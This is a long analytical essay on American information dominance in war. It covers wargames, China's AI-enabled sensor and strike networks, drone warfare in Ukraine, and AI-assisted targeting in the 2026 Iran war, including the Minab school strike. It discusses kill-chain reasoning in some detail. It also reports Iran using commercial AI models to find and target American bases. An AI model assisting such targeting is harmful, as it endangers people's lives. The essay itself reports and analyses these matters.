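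The Chinese and Russian teams also attacked American information systems at the start, in much the same way each time. American teams lost sensors, links and sometimes supply networks. They found ways around the damage, but usually too late to change the result.

Distance made this worse, because China and Russia would fight close to home, where they can use landlines and other well-protected communications. American forces would depend more on satellites and long-range networks, so equal damage to both sides' long-distance links would hurt the Americans more.

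Dougherty's alternative is "degradation dominance", which means fighting well enough with damaged information systems while doing similar damage to the enemy's. Junior commanders who lost contact with headquarters would make their own decisions. He would replace one large network with many small ones that can work alone, and use devices that translate data between incompatible radios. Against a mass of armoured vehicles, he would accept approximate locations and use larger numbers of affordable weapons. He would keep slow, exact targeting for cases like a hypersonic missile aimed at a strategic target.

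Dougherty's precedent is night fighting. After Vietnam, where enemies had used darkness to escape American firepower, the United States bought night-vision equipment and trained until its troops fought better at night than anyone else. He hopes that China and Russia would likewise see little point in creating confusion if American forces coped with it better than their own.

The wargames support Dougherty's diagnosis better than his remedy. American teams did badly once their systems failed. Dougherty expects China's and Russia's centralised command to suffer even more in such conditions, which is plausible, but in the games the American teams usually suffered more when they used current methods. The games also depended on guesses about the weapons of 2030.

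Dougherty's proposals could also make a war harder to contain. In one war game, a Russian team attacked the American air operations centre at Ramstein in Germany, and the Americans moved its work to a base in the United States. This frustrated the Russian team, which did not want to strike so deep into American territory. Dougherty would create more dilemmas of this kind. He would also make satellites resistant to jamming, so that an enemy had to either leave them alone or physically destroy them. That may well deter an attack, but if it doesn't, the options left to the enemy are more dangerous than the ones Dougherty would remove.

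### Whether AI could restore dominance

Dougherty thought dominance was unlikely to return "barring some wholly unforeseen event". He was writing in 2021, when AI systems could do far less, so someone who hopes to restore dominance can reply that AI is such an event. Admiral Paparo expects AI to bring "decision superiority", which was already a goal in *Joint Vision 2020*.

The wargames offer some support for this reply. American teams lost partly because people could not make sense of fragmentary information in time. AI might assemble a usable picture from whichever sensors survived, and if it ran on a ship or vehicle, it would not need a link to a distant headquarters. AI that finds software flaws might also let American forces disable more of the enemy's network than Dougherty assumed.

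Dougherty saw a smaller role for AI, mainly in reducing the mental load on commanders and speeding up their decisions. He objected to the Pentagon's ambition of connecting "every sensor to every shooter" because this is hard in peacetime and nearly impossible under attack. Better AI only partly solves this problem, since software cannot analyse data that jamming has kept from reaching it. He also recommended deceiving the enemy's automated systems, a tactic China can also use against American systems.

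China also has AI, which is a more basic difficulty. In 1991 the United States had radar aircraft and Iraq had nothing comparable. To recreate that advantage, the United States would need a large lead in the AI its forces actually use, and would have to keep it long enough to win a war. AI seems more likely to help American forces work with poor information, which is closer to Dougherty's aim than to the one he criticised.

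### How long the advantage lasted

Dougherty wrote in 2021 that the United States had held an advantage in using information for roughly 40 years, and had been dominant "from 1990 until very recently". In an essay later that year, he called the same dominance "imagined". American dominance was real against some opponents and untested against others, so any estimate of how long it lasted depends on the opponent.

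The American information advantage over Iraq's regular army lasted at least twelve years and was still intact when that army collapsed in 2003. During the invasion that year, a sandstorm blinded most optical sensors, but the radar on Joint STARS aircraft still found Iraqi troops leaving Baghdad to reinforce the Medina Division, and American bombers attacked them.

The American advantage shrank within about a year, when the opponent changed. In 2004 and 2005, the same type of aircraft spent much of its time over Iraq watching the roads ahead of American convoys for insurgents. Replaying old radar data helped analysts trace who had driven to the site of a roadside bomb. But as late as 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, developers were still hoping to tell people from sheep by radar. The Americans had far better sensors than the insurgents, which gave them an information advantage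 but not dominance.

The latest plausible end date for American information dominance over China and Russia is 2018, when the Pentagon's strategists were already treating information systems as a weakness. That dominance therefore lasted at most 27 years from the Gulf War, and probably less, perhaps 15 to 25 years, because both countries must have developed their means of attack some time before American wargames reflected them. This estimate assumes that the United States would have dominated a war with either country in the 1990s, but it never fought one.

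## China's sensor and strike networks

In 1996 China tested missiles in the waters around Taiwan to warn the island against moving towards independence. The United States sent two aircraft carriers to the area, and China backed down. According to the Belfer Center's *The Great Military Rivalry*, the United States would be highly unlikely to respond the same way today, because carriers so close to the Chinese mainland would be in much greater danger.

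Much of that danger comes from long-range missiles. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in April 2026 that China had added 50 DF-26 missiles in 2025, for a total of 550. The DF-26 is a ballistic missile with a version for attacking ships. Trevithick (2026), in *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks*, reproduces a satellite image of a full-scale target shaped like an American carrier on a desert range in Xinjiang. The French officers who wanted fourteen torpedo boats for the price of one ironclad had a similar idea, but a torpedo boat's crew could see the ship they were attacking, while a missile crew a thousand miles away needs someone else to find it.

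China has put many sensors into orbit. FPRI (2016), an American think tank, counted 115 operational Chinese government and military satellites in January 2015, including 37 for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. China has launched many more since. CNAS (2019), another American think tank, warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

### Informatised and intelligentised war

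The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft. "Informatisation" connects them through data links and computer networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI to automate operations and support decisions. According to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by CSET researchers, China has made significant progress in the first two phases and is urgently pursuing the third.

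In informatised war, the side with the better network can aim its weapons precisely and coordinate its forces. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, calls winning the information war "the fundamental function of our military" (translation quoted in Atlantic Council, 2026). This view resembles that of the American *Joint Vision 2010*, but by the Atlantic Council's reading, the PLA thinks the information war is already under way in peacetime.

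Chinese doctrine uses the term "system destruction warfare" for defeating an enemy by breaking the network it depends on. The PLA would strike sensors, communications and command posts, rather than try to destroy every ship and aircraft, so that those that survived could no longer fight as one force. The Chinese teams in Dougherty's wargames began nearly every war this way.

The doctrine also includes "multi-domain precision warfare", which *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes as using AI to help find and strike the weak points in an enemy's system. Libicki had thought that outsiders could rarely tell which links in a network mattered. The PLA hopes AI can identify these links from large amounts of data, though an enemy who expects this can feed it misleading data.

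China's interest in intelligentised war also reflects doubts about its own forces. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, the country's leaders have little faith in the PLA's commanders and fear that the force could not keep up in a fast-moving war. Software that anticipates an enemy's moves might partly make up for its officers' limited combat experience. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Defense News that Chinese scholars openly acknowledge in published work that the country "cannot currently close the overall gap" with the United States in military AI (*Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

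Such admissions deserve some weight, since Chinese state media usually overstate China's capabilities. But researchers anywhere may stress a gap to win funding. American institutions selected and translated most of the Chinese military writing that English-speaking readers see, and they may have favoured the more threatening passages.

### A strike on a moving ship

Suppose an American carrier is sailing 1,500 kilometres from the Chinese coast, and the PLA wants to hit it with a ballistic missile.

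China must first detect the carrier. Satellites with cameras produce detailed images but can't see through cloud. Radar satellites work at night and in bad weather, and others detect a ship's radar and radio signals. Most of what they collect shows empty sea or merchant ships. AI can discard the empty images, strengthen faint signals and flag ships that depart from normal traffic, and the PLA has asked suppliers for software to do all of this. The carrier's crew can respond by switching off radar and radio, moving under cloud, or changing course when no satellite is overhead, though each additional satellite shortens those gaps in coverage.

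After detecting a ship, the PLA must identify it, because a large radar echo may come from a carrier or a container ship. AI can compare the echo's shape with intercepted signals and with the positions that merchant ships broadcast. Training it requires images of warships and recordings of their radars, many of which are secret. *China's AI Arsenal* reports that the PLA lacks many such data sets. Decoys and false radio signals exploit this weakness, and a mistake could waste scarce missiles or sink a neutral ship.

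The carrier is hard to track because it keeps moving. At 30 knots it covers about 56 kilometres in an hour, in a direction the PLA may not know.

| Time since last sighting | Farthest the ship can have gone | Area that may contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 70 km² |
| 15 minutes | 14 km | 600 km² |
| 30 minutes | 28 km | 2,400 km² |
| 60 minutes | 56 km | 9,700 km² |

The area that must be searched for a ship grows with the square of the delay after a sighting, so halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter. AI helps by combining data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ships, judging whether two sightings are of the same vessel, and predicting its course. US forces can shoot down the drones and aircraft or jam the links that carry their data.

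AI can then suggest which weapon to use, but a commander still has to authorise the strike. An attack on the command post would delay the decision, as would false data that made the commander doubt the target.

The missile also needs updates in flight. If it flies for 15 minutes and starts with a sighting that is already 10 minutes old, the carrier could be anywhere within 23 kilometres of that sighting when the missile arrives. If the missile's own sensor can search a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, and the ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the missile has about a 19% chance of finding it. The carrier would still be inside the circle if the sighting were less than 11 minutes old on arrival. Trevithick considers some very long-range strikes difficult or impossible without regular updates after launch. AI can route these updates through whichever links still work, but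 jamming the last link, to the missile itself, may be enough to make it miss.

Finally, the missile must distinguish the carrier from the sea and any decoys, and survive interceptors from the carrier's escorts. Even after a hit, the PLA must still assess the damage, which the coalition struggled to do in 1991.

If each of these six steps works 90% of the time, the whole strike succeeds 53% of the time. A defender who cuts the success rate of one step to 30% reduces the strike's success rate to 18%. A "kill web", which links many sensors and weapons so that any sensor can support any weapon, is meant to prevent this. With three independent ways of completing the weak step, each working 30% of the time, the strike's success rate recovers to 39%. But if all three ways depend on the same relay satellite or data centre, the defender can disable all three by attacking it.

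### What the PLA is buying

Procurement documents are among the best public evidence of how China is developing these abilities. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, CSET's McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. They selected the notices with keyword searches and language models, used the models to extract prices and bidders, and checked some of the results by hand. They looked closely at the 338 organisations, out of 1,560 winners, that won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parent organisations where they could.

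Of the 338 organisations, 243 were firms that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions. But their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned firms, which took about 63% of the known value of contracts won by the 338. Eleven of the fifteen most successful organisations were state-owned firms or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. China therefore seems to be bringing in new suppliers while established ones keep the largest contracts. Firms that reported no state ownership won 61% of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, almost the same rate as state-owned firms, although the notices list only the three most competitive bids.

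Many of the purchases correspond to steps in a long-range strike. An institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned firm that won 90 contracts, sold the PLA a module for processing and fusing data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation won a contract for AI that recognises magnetic anomalies, which can reveal a submarine. iFlytek Digital, the most successful of the new suppliers, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for decision support.

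iFlytek Digital also shows how uncertain the ownership categories are. It reports no state ownership, but executives of its former parent company, iFlytek, were among the ultimate beneficiaries when ownership changed in 2021, and iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues expect that many other firms in this group have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The study covers only public notices, which are a small fraction of China's military purchases. The 2,090 notices that state a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, but from May to December the number rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. CSET judged in an earlier study that China and the United States spent roughly the same amount on military AI. The newer data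 can't confirm this, because the most important contracts are probably secret.

Probasco and colleagues read a large subset of more than 9,000 requests in which the PLA described what it wanted. Many were for ways to find, identify and track ships. Many others concerned submarines, which the United States is better at hiding than China is. The PLA also wanted AI to detect and interfere with satellite communications. Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

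Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas and expects some to fail. This is a sensible way for a follower to learn. The documents don't show which products worked or reached the troops, and outside researchers can't easily check the findings because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual ones.

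The PLA is still following the United States in some respects. *China's AI Arsenal* describes PLA requests that closely resemble an American programme for connecting the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. Dougherty thought that goal nearly impossible to achieve under attack, and China would face the same difficulty.

### American plans to break the network

American officers call the sensors, links, computers and command posts behind a strike "C5ISRT", short for command, control, computing, communications, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. Admiral Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has called countering this network his top priority.

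The Atlantic Council's paper, which three serving officers wrote with a member of the Council's staff, lists what American forces would target, including the sensors that detect them, the links that carry targeting data, the command posts that authorise attacks, and the sources of information on which Chinese leaders rely. The paper also recommends more deception and decoys, and operations that surprise the PLA and make it reveal how it would respond, so that American forces could study the response before a war.

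Showing that one can blind a radar may deter an attack, but it also gives the radar's owner a chance to fix the weakness. Keeping the method secret preserves it for a war, but an enemy can't be deterred by a method it doesn't know about. The paper argues that revealing a capability can be worthwhile in a long peacetime competition.

The paper also describes American forces as unprepared, with no agreed definition of the task and no organisation designed for it across the services. Approving new software for use on military networks takes about a year, and the paper recommends cutting this to 60 days. In a year, a PLA team working to a three-month deadline could finish several prototypes. The recommendation to buy more commercial software calls for some caution, because Vannevar Labs, which sells software to the military, supported the paper's publication. Much of the paper concerns influencing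 what foreign leaders and citizens think in peacetime, and it gives little detail on how to stop a missile from finding a carrier. Any detailed plans for that are presumably secret.

Disrupting satellites would affect the two sides differently. FPRI argued in 2016 that China depended on satellites much less than the United States did. That is probably still true near Taiwan, where China can also use land-based radars and send aircraft and drones from nearby bases. But a missile aimed at a ship far out in the Pacific is much harder to guide without satellites. As China extends its reach, it becomes more dependent on them, a vulnerability its doctrine tries to exploit in American forces.

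The PLA's use of AI to compensate for inexperienced officers adds to that vulnerability. If decision software depends on data from the network, an officer who loses the connection also loses the software's advice when he most needs his own judgement. Running the software locally would help, but the software would still have less data.

### Rounds's warning and Blair's "mirage"

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said at the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2026 that China was creating its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American system for coordinating strikes. He said American officials had known about this work, but in the past year the integration of AI and quantum computing had moved "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined".

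Rounds has access to classified intelligence, so his surprise is worth taking seriously, but in Trevithick's account he gave no figures or examples that outsiders could check. Surprise also depends on what people expected. The Soviet bomb surprised CIA analysts in 1949 because their forecast was wrong, and it would have been just as dangerous if they had predicted the date correctly.

Several analysts interviewed by Defense News in April 2026 thought that China did not expect to equal the United States soon and was instead choosing particular uses of AI. Examples included software to cover blind spots in a frigate's air defences and a test, shown on state television, in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. A Taiwan-based analyst thought China might already be ahead in AI for drone swarms. *China's AI Arsenal* lists computing power, technical talent and operational experience as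 remaining American advantages, but predicts that technological leads will be "ultimately short-lived".

These views are compatible with Rounds's warning, because China can be behind overall and still advance faster than American officials expected in the network that most threatens American ships.

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific and later served as director of national intelligence, called China's military edge a mirage in a June 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs. He argued that China cannot conquer Taiwan now and is unlikely to be able to soon. Semafor reports that Blair thinks trends in military technology favour Taiwan and the United States, and accuses the army generals who dominate the PLA of "breathtaking ignorance" of war at sea.

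Some think tanks have published wargames that China won, but Blair says these gave too much weight to China's missiles and ignored countermeasures that could make them "ineffective". In passages of his essay that the news site Domino Theory quotes, he says China was "consistently thwarted" in its attempts to take Taiwan in Pentagon games that included both sides' secret systems. If Blair is right, the United States may already have good ways to stop China from using satellite data to hit American ships. The public can't judge how good these methods are, and games from earlier in the past decade would not reflect China's latest sensors or AI.

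Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, accepts that an invasion would be very difficult but rejects Blair's confidence that it would fail. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026), he objects that Blair counts American improvements but gives too little attention to Chinese ones. Over about a decade, the US Air Force built 22 hardened aircraft shelters at its bases in the region, while China built more than 400. China also has about 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles besides its 550 DF-26s. The number of missiles matters even if American countermeasures work well, because a defence that stops 90% of them would let through two in an attack of 20 and 20 in an attack of 200.

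Blair's account seems to conflict with the American wargame that "failed miserably" in 2020, and with Dougherty's games, in which American teams usually suffered more when both sides' information systems failed. This may be partly because the games measured different things. The United States could lose its information dominance, along with many ships and aircraft, and still prevent an invasion. Taiwan's defenders only need to stop a fleet crossing a narrow sea, which is easier than finding and protecting targets across the western Pacific. Blair may therefore be right about Taiwan even if the American information advantage has shrunk a great deal.

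The clearest US loss is the freedom to send carriers close to the Chinese coast. The United States had that freedom in 1996, but China took at most 22 years to make it unreliable. By 2018, US strategists were also treating their own information systems as a weakness. The United States still has an advantage underwater, because submarines are still hard to find, and probably far from China's coast, where Chinese missiles depend on a longer and more fragile chain of sensors and communications links.

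The scholars Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich expected this kind of erosion to divide the ocean. China would control the area over its mainland, the United States would control the area over most of its allies' territory, and neither side could move freely in between. FPRI considered this outcome unacceptable and unlikely, and thought Biddle and Oelrich had underestimated Chinese missiles and sensors. If the ocean did divide this way, the two sides would have a form of information parity in the middle zone, where each could find and strike the other's ships. AI would widen that zone if it helped find ships more than it helped hide them, and better decoys and jamming would narrow it.

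## The wars in Ukraine and Iran

On land, eastern Ukraine already resembles the contested middle zone that Biddle and Oelrich predicted for the western Pacific. Each army can find and strike most of what moves near the front, and neither can advance freely. No other large war has come so close to information parity. The 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran was much less equal. The attackers had better sensors, better software and control of the air, but almost nine months after their first strikes they still had not won.

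### How both armies came to see the front

Small drones carry out most of the surveillance in Ukraine, and many have thermal cameras that work at night. Commercial satellites photograph depots and bridges farther behind the front. Battlefield software such as Ukraine's Delta puts drone sightings, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map. Russia was slower to field such software, but *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) lists Russia among the states now adopting AI systems that support commanders' decisions.

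Ukraine's information parity with Russia depends partly on US decisions. Russia has its own satellites, while Ukraine relies on foreign companies and allied governments for much of its satellite imagery. In March 2025, the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and Ukraine's access to some commercial images, for about a week.

Russian and Ukrainian forces watch each other closely, as an episode in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) shows. In January 2025, Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, where nobody knew which side held a trench that Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy the next day. The Russians were listening to Ukrainian radio, so he pretended to be calling for help from inside the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search it. The Ukrainians learned who held the trench by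 watching the Russians respond to the intercepted call.

Only two Russians were holding that position. When a drone is likely to spot any group of vehicles within minutes, commanders lose less by spreading their troops thinly, and attackers often advance on foot in twos and threes. Breakthroughs are very hard because they normally require an attacker to mass superior forces at one point before the defender can react, and the defender can now see those forces assembling. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives had advanced by 15 to 70 metres a day, whereas the coalition's armour in the Gulf War averaged about 70 metres a minute.

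Drones only partly explain why the front in Ukraine is so hard to break through. It had already hardened by late 2022, before either side had small attack drones in large numbers, and mines and artillery did much to stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Neither side controls the air, and armoured attacks without that control would have led to heavy losses in any war since 1940.

An army that can see most of its enemy's movements may still not know what the enemy intends. In August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by sending thousands of troops into the Kursk region, even though Russia had drones and satellites. Ukraine had kept the plan secret even from many of its own officers. Even if Russian commanders had seen the troops gathering, they could have mistaken them for a defensive reserve.

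Drones now also cause most of the casualties. Gardels's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying that Ukrainian drone units caused 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026. Schmidt has founded companies that develop drones for Ukraine, so he has an interest in the figure, but other analysts also attribute most Russian casualties to drones.

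### Jamming, cables and AI guidance

In 2023, pilots of most small attack drones received video and sent commands over a radio link. Both armies jammed these links because a drone is useless without one, as Scharre (2024) explained in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* after visiting Ukrainian drone pilots. By early 2024, jammers were common in trenches and on vehicles. When pilots changed frequencies, the jammers' makers covered the new ones.

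In spring 2024 Russian units began using drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the video, so there is no radio signal to jam or to trace back to the pilot, but the spool adds weight and the cable can snag or break. Russia used many of these drones in the Kursk region, where they helped to cut the main Ukrainian supply road. In March 2025 Ukraine lost almost all of the territory it held there. By then Ukrainian units had fibre-optic drones too. Unable to jam these drones, both armies hung nets over roads, tried to shoot the drones down and hunted their pilots.

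Software can also help drones get around jamming. Many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last several hundred metres to a target on their own if they lose the link to their operator. Some long-range drones travel up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Camouflage is a cheap defence against automatic targeting. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged.

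The following times are approximate, since units try out new equipment long before an army has it in quantity.

| Innovation | Response | Time to the response |
|---|---|---|
| American satellite-guided Excalibur shells | Russian jamming | about 6 weeks |
| Radio-controlled attack drones, common in 2023 | Jammers in trenches and on vehicles, early 2024 | under a year |
| Russian fibre-optic drones, spring 2024 | Ukrainian fibre-optic drones, early 2025 | about 10 months |
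| Russia's Shahed attack drones, autumn 2022 | Cheap Ukrainian interceptor drones in quantity, 2025 | nearly 3 years |

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur shell's success rate had fallen from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The slowest responses were those that depended on manufacturing. Jamming a known signal needs little new equipment, but copying the fibre-optic drone required a supply of cable and spools, and cheap interception required a new kind of aircraft.

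Leads therefore exist in Ukraine, but they rarely last long enough to decide much. An army advancing 70 metres a day would gain about 21 kilometres during a ten-month lead. That was enough to matter in Kursk, because the Ukrainian foothold was small and depended on very few roads.

### AI in the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The main campaign stopped on 8 April, but fighting later resumed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf oil reaches the ocean, was effectively blockaded.

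The use of Palantir's Maven Smart System is well established. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described its role in Iran at a Palantir conference. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* recounts that Maven fused intelligence from many sources, identified the unit best placed to hit each target, and proposed how to attack and with which munitions.

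Reports differ on how the US military used Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps intelligence officers identify "points of interest". These accounts may differ because the reporters' sources define "target" differently. *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports a senior Pentagon official's claim that Grok,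 a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, also played a part in the strikes.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes two American commanders who described very large time savings from AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days took seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, said that threat warnings used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now took two or three seconds. Neither man published measurements, but Conley's claim is more useful because it concerns a specific task and implies a speed-up of about 600 times.

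The number of strikes is weaker evidence of what AI contributed. A thousand targets on the first day is one every 86 seconds, but American planners had years to prepare a list of Iranian sites. The average after that was about 320 a day. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Faster software gets through known targets sooner, but it helps with the rest only if it can also find what Iran has hidden.

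### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to O'Connor, they killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, and what follows comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters.

The Iranian primary school that was attacked had once been part of a military site. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays American coverage, reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and that American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command then prepared coordinates from the old entry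 without checking it against current images.

Some of the command's staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials ignored repeated alerts, for "expediency", to recheck old intelligence.

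It is still disputed whether AI was to blame for the Minab strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Both accounts can be true, because a system that works as designed will recommend striking a school if its database lists the school as a barracks. In 1988, without any AI, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

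AI is good at comparing old and new satellite images, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Even without AI, the 2019 note could have prevented the strike if the officers who prepared the attack had been able to see it.

The school strike is only one case, and nobody has published an error rate for the whole campaign. The available figures are from Pentagon data for 2024, when Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Today's models are much better, but even perfect object recognition would have helped at Minab only if somebody had applied it to a recent image.

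### What Iran had

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region between 28 February and 8 April, according to *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Iranian attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. One was an E-3, a $300 million radar aircraft, and the United States has only 15 left. Iran also hit five refuelling aircraft and several ground radars, so some of its most valuable hits reduced what American forces could see.

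An Iranian Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, and a Patriot interceptor costs $4 million. The United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors and 50% to 80% of its THAAD interceptors, which protect against ballistic missiles, and replacing them will take years.

It is harder to establish how much Iran gained from foreign satellites. After a shorter war with Israel and the United States in June 2025, an Iranian deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, said that disruption of the American GPS had pushed the country towards alternatives such as China's BeiDou. His statement is evidence of intent, but not that BeiDou guided any missile in 2026. The evidence on satellite imagery is also inconclusive. An airbase's position is public and fixed, but Iran would have needed recent pictures, an observer nearby or luck to aim at particular aircraft.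 Companies in several countries sell recent satellite pictures.

Probasco, citing Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), writes that Iran also used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. The Anthropic report covers attempts to misuse Claude, so both sides may have been using the same company's models. Evidence that Iran asked a model for help does not show that the answer led to a hit. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) judges that AI "almost certainly" improved Iran's targeting, surveillance and cyber operations, but did not fundamentally change how it fights.

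In September, both sides were still attacking each other's sensors and communications. American strikes on 1 September appeared to focus on the radars and other systems Iran uses to find ships, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 1, 2026* (2026). Two days later, Iran's regular army said it had aimed at satellite communications at an airbase in Kuwait.

Superior information clearly helped the Americans control the air over Iran and strike thousands of targets while losing few people. Cooper says they achieved their military objectives, which he describes as degrading Iran's ability to project power, in less than 40 days. That is hard to reconcile with a blockaded strait in November. Iran needs very little information to keep the strait closed, because it is less than 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest and a coastal radar or a man with binoculars can find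 a tanker there. By contrast, a warship is hard to find in the open Pacific.

Nobody can say how the same campaign would have gone without AI, so the war is a poor test of what AI alone contributed. It is a better test of whether faster targeting brings victory. The American advantage was large but did not reopen the strait. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

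### Scharre's levelling argument

According to Scharre (2026), the war with Iran is the United States' first experience of an era in which drones and AI help weaker states and armed groups fight stronger ones. Stealth and precision weapons gave the United States a long lead because few others could build them. Cheap drones need no special technology, and Ukraine makes four million a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. A $300,000 drone boat can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ukraine used drone boats and missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

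Scharre argues, much as Horowitz does, that rivals obtain comparable commercial AI models within months, so the advantage goes to whichever military adopts the technology best. As evidence, he cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the average gap between the two sides' military technology was less than three years.

Scharre has good evidence that weaker states can now do more damage, but it is doubtful that this puts them on a level with stronger states. Iran lost its leader and took 13,000 strikes, and Scharre says that the United States "dominated the skies". Iran's ability to inflict losses and outlast its enemy's patience is important, but North Vietnam could do the same without drones or AI.

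His comparison of prices also needs care, because an interceptor's price should be compared with the value of what it protects, not with the price of the drone. A $4 million interceptor is a bargain if it saves a $300 million aircraft. The shortage of interceptors is a more serious problem, but it may be temporary because newer models are much cheaper. Scharre reports that the American Merops costs around $15,000, and Maurin puts Ukraine's Sting at $2,500, which is less than even the lowest estimate for a Shahed. Ukraine took nearly three years after the first Shaheds appeared to get such weapons in quantity, and the United States could have learned from it sooner.

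Scharre's claim of "technological parity" is about AI models, and is less convincing when applied to whole armed forces. An armed group that downloads an open-weight model gets none of the American satellites, aircraft and secret databases that Maven draws on. Scharre accepts part of this point, since he regards computing power as a remaining American advantage and wants to restrict China's access to chips.

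Scharre uses Biddle's finding to show that methods decide wars between technological equals. The finding also suggests that rough technological parity is normal, and that the American wars with Iraq in 1991 and 2003 were exceptions. If so, the United States is losing the advantage it had in those wars, but the new technologies are not creating an unusual kind of war.

### Whether AI helps the hider or the finder

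The wars in Ukraine and Iran suggest different answers to this question. Near the front in Ukraine, forces searching for targets have the advantage over anything that moves in the open. In Iran, the attackers ran short of known targets while Iran was still firing.

In a RAND study of four competitions that AI could reshape, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) expect hiders to do better than most officers assume. They propose "fog of war machines", AI systems that manage deception the way other systems manage targeting. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, these machines would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops while no satellite was overhead and reveal some real units to add to the confusion. Commanders have used all of these tricks before, but often only when a talented amateur happened to be available, whereas software could run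 them continuously.

One reason the study gives for its view is that fusing data from many sensors into one correct picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This argument is weakened by the fact that a finder rarely needs the perfect answer and can often get a good approximation quickly. The study's other reason, that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have, is more persuasive.

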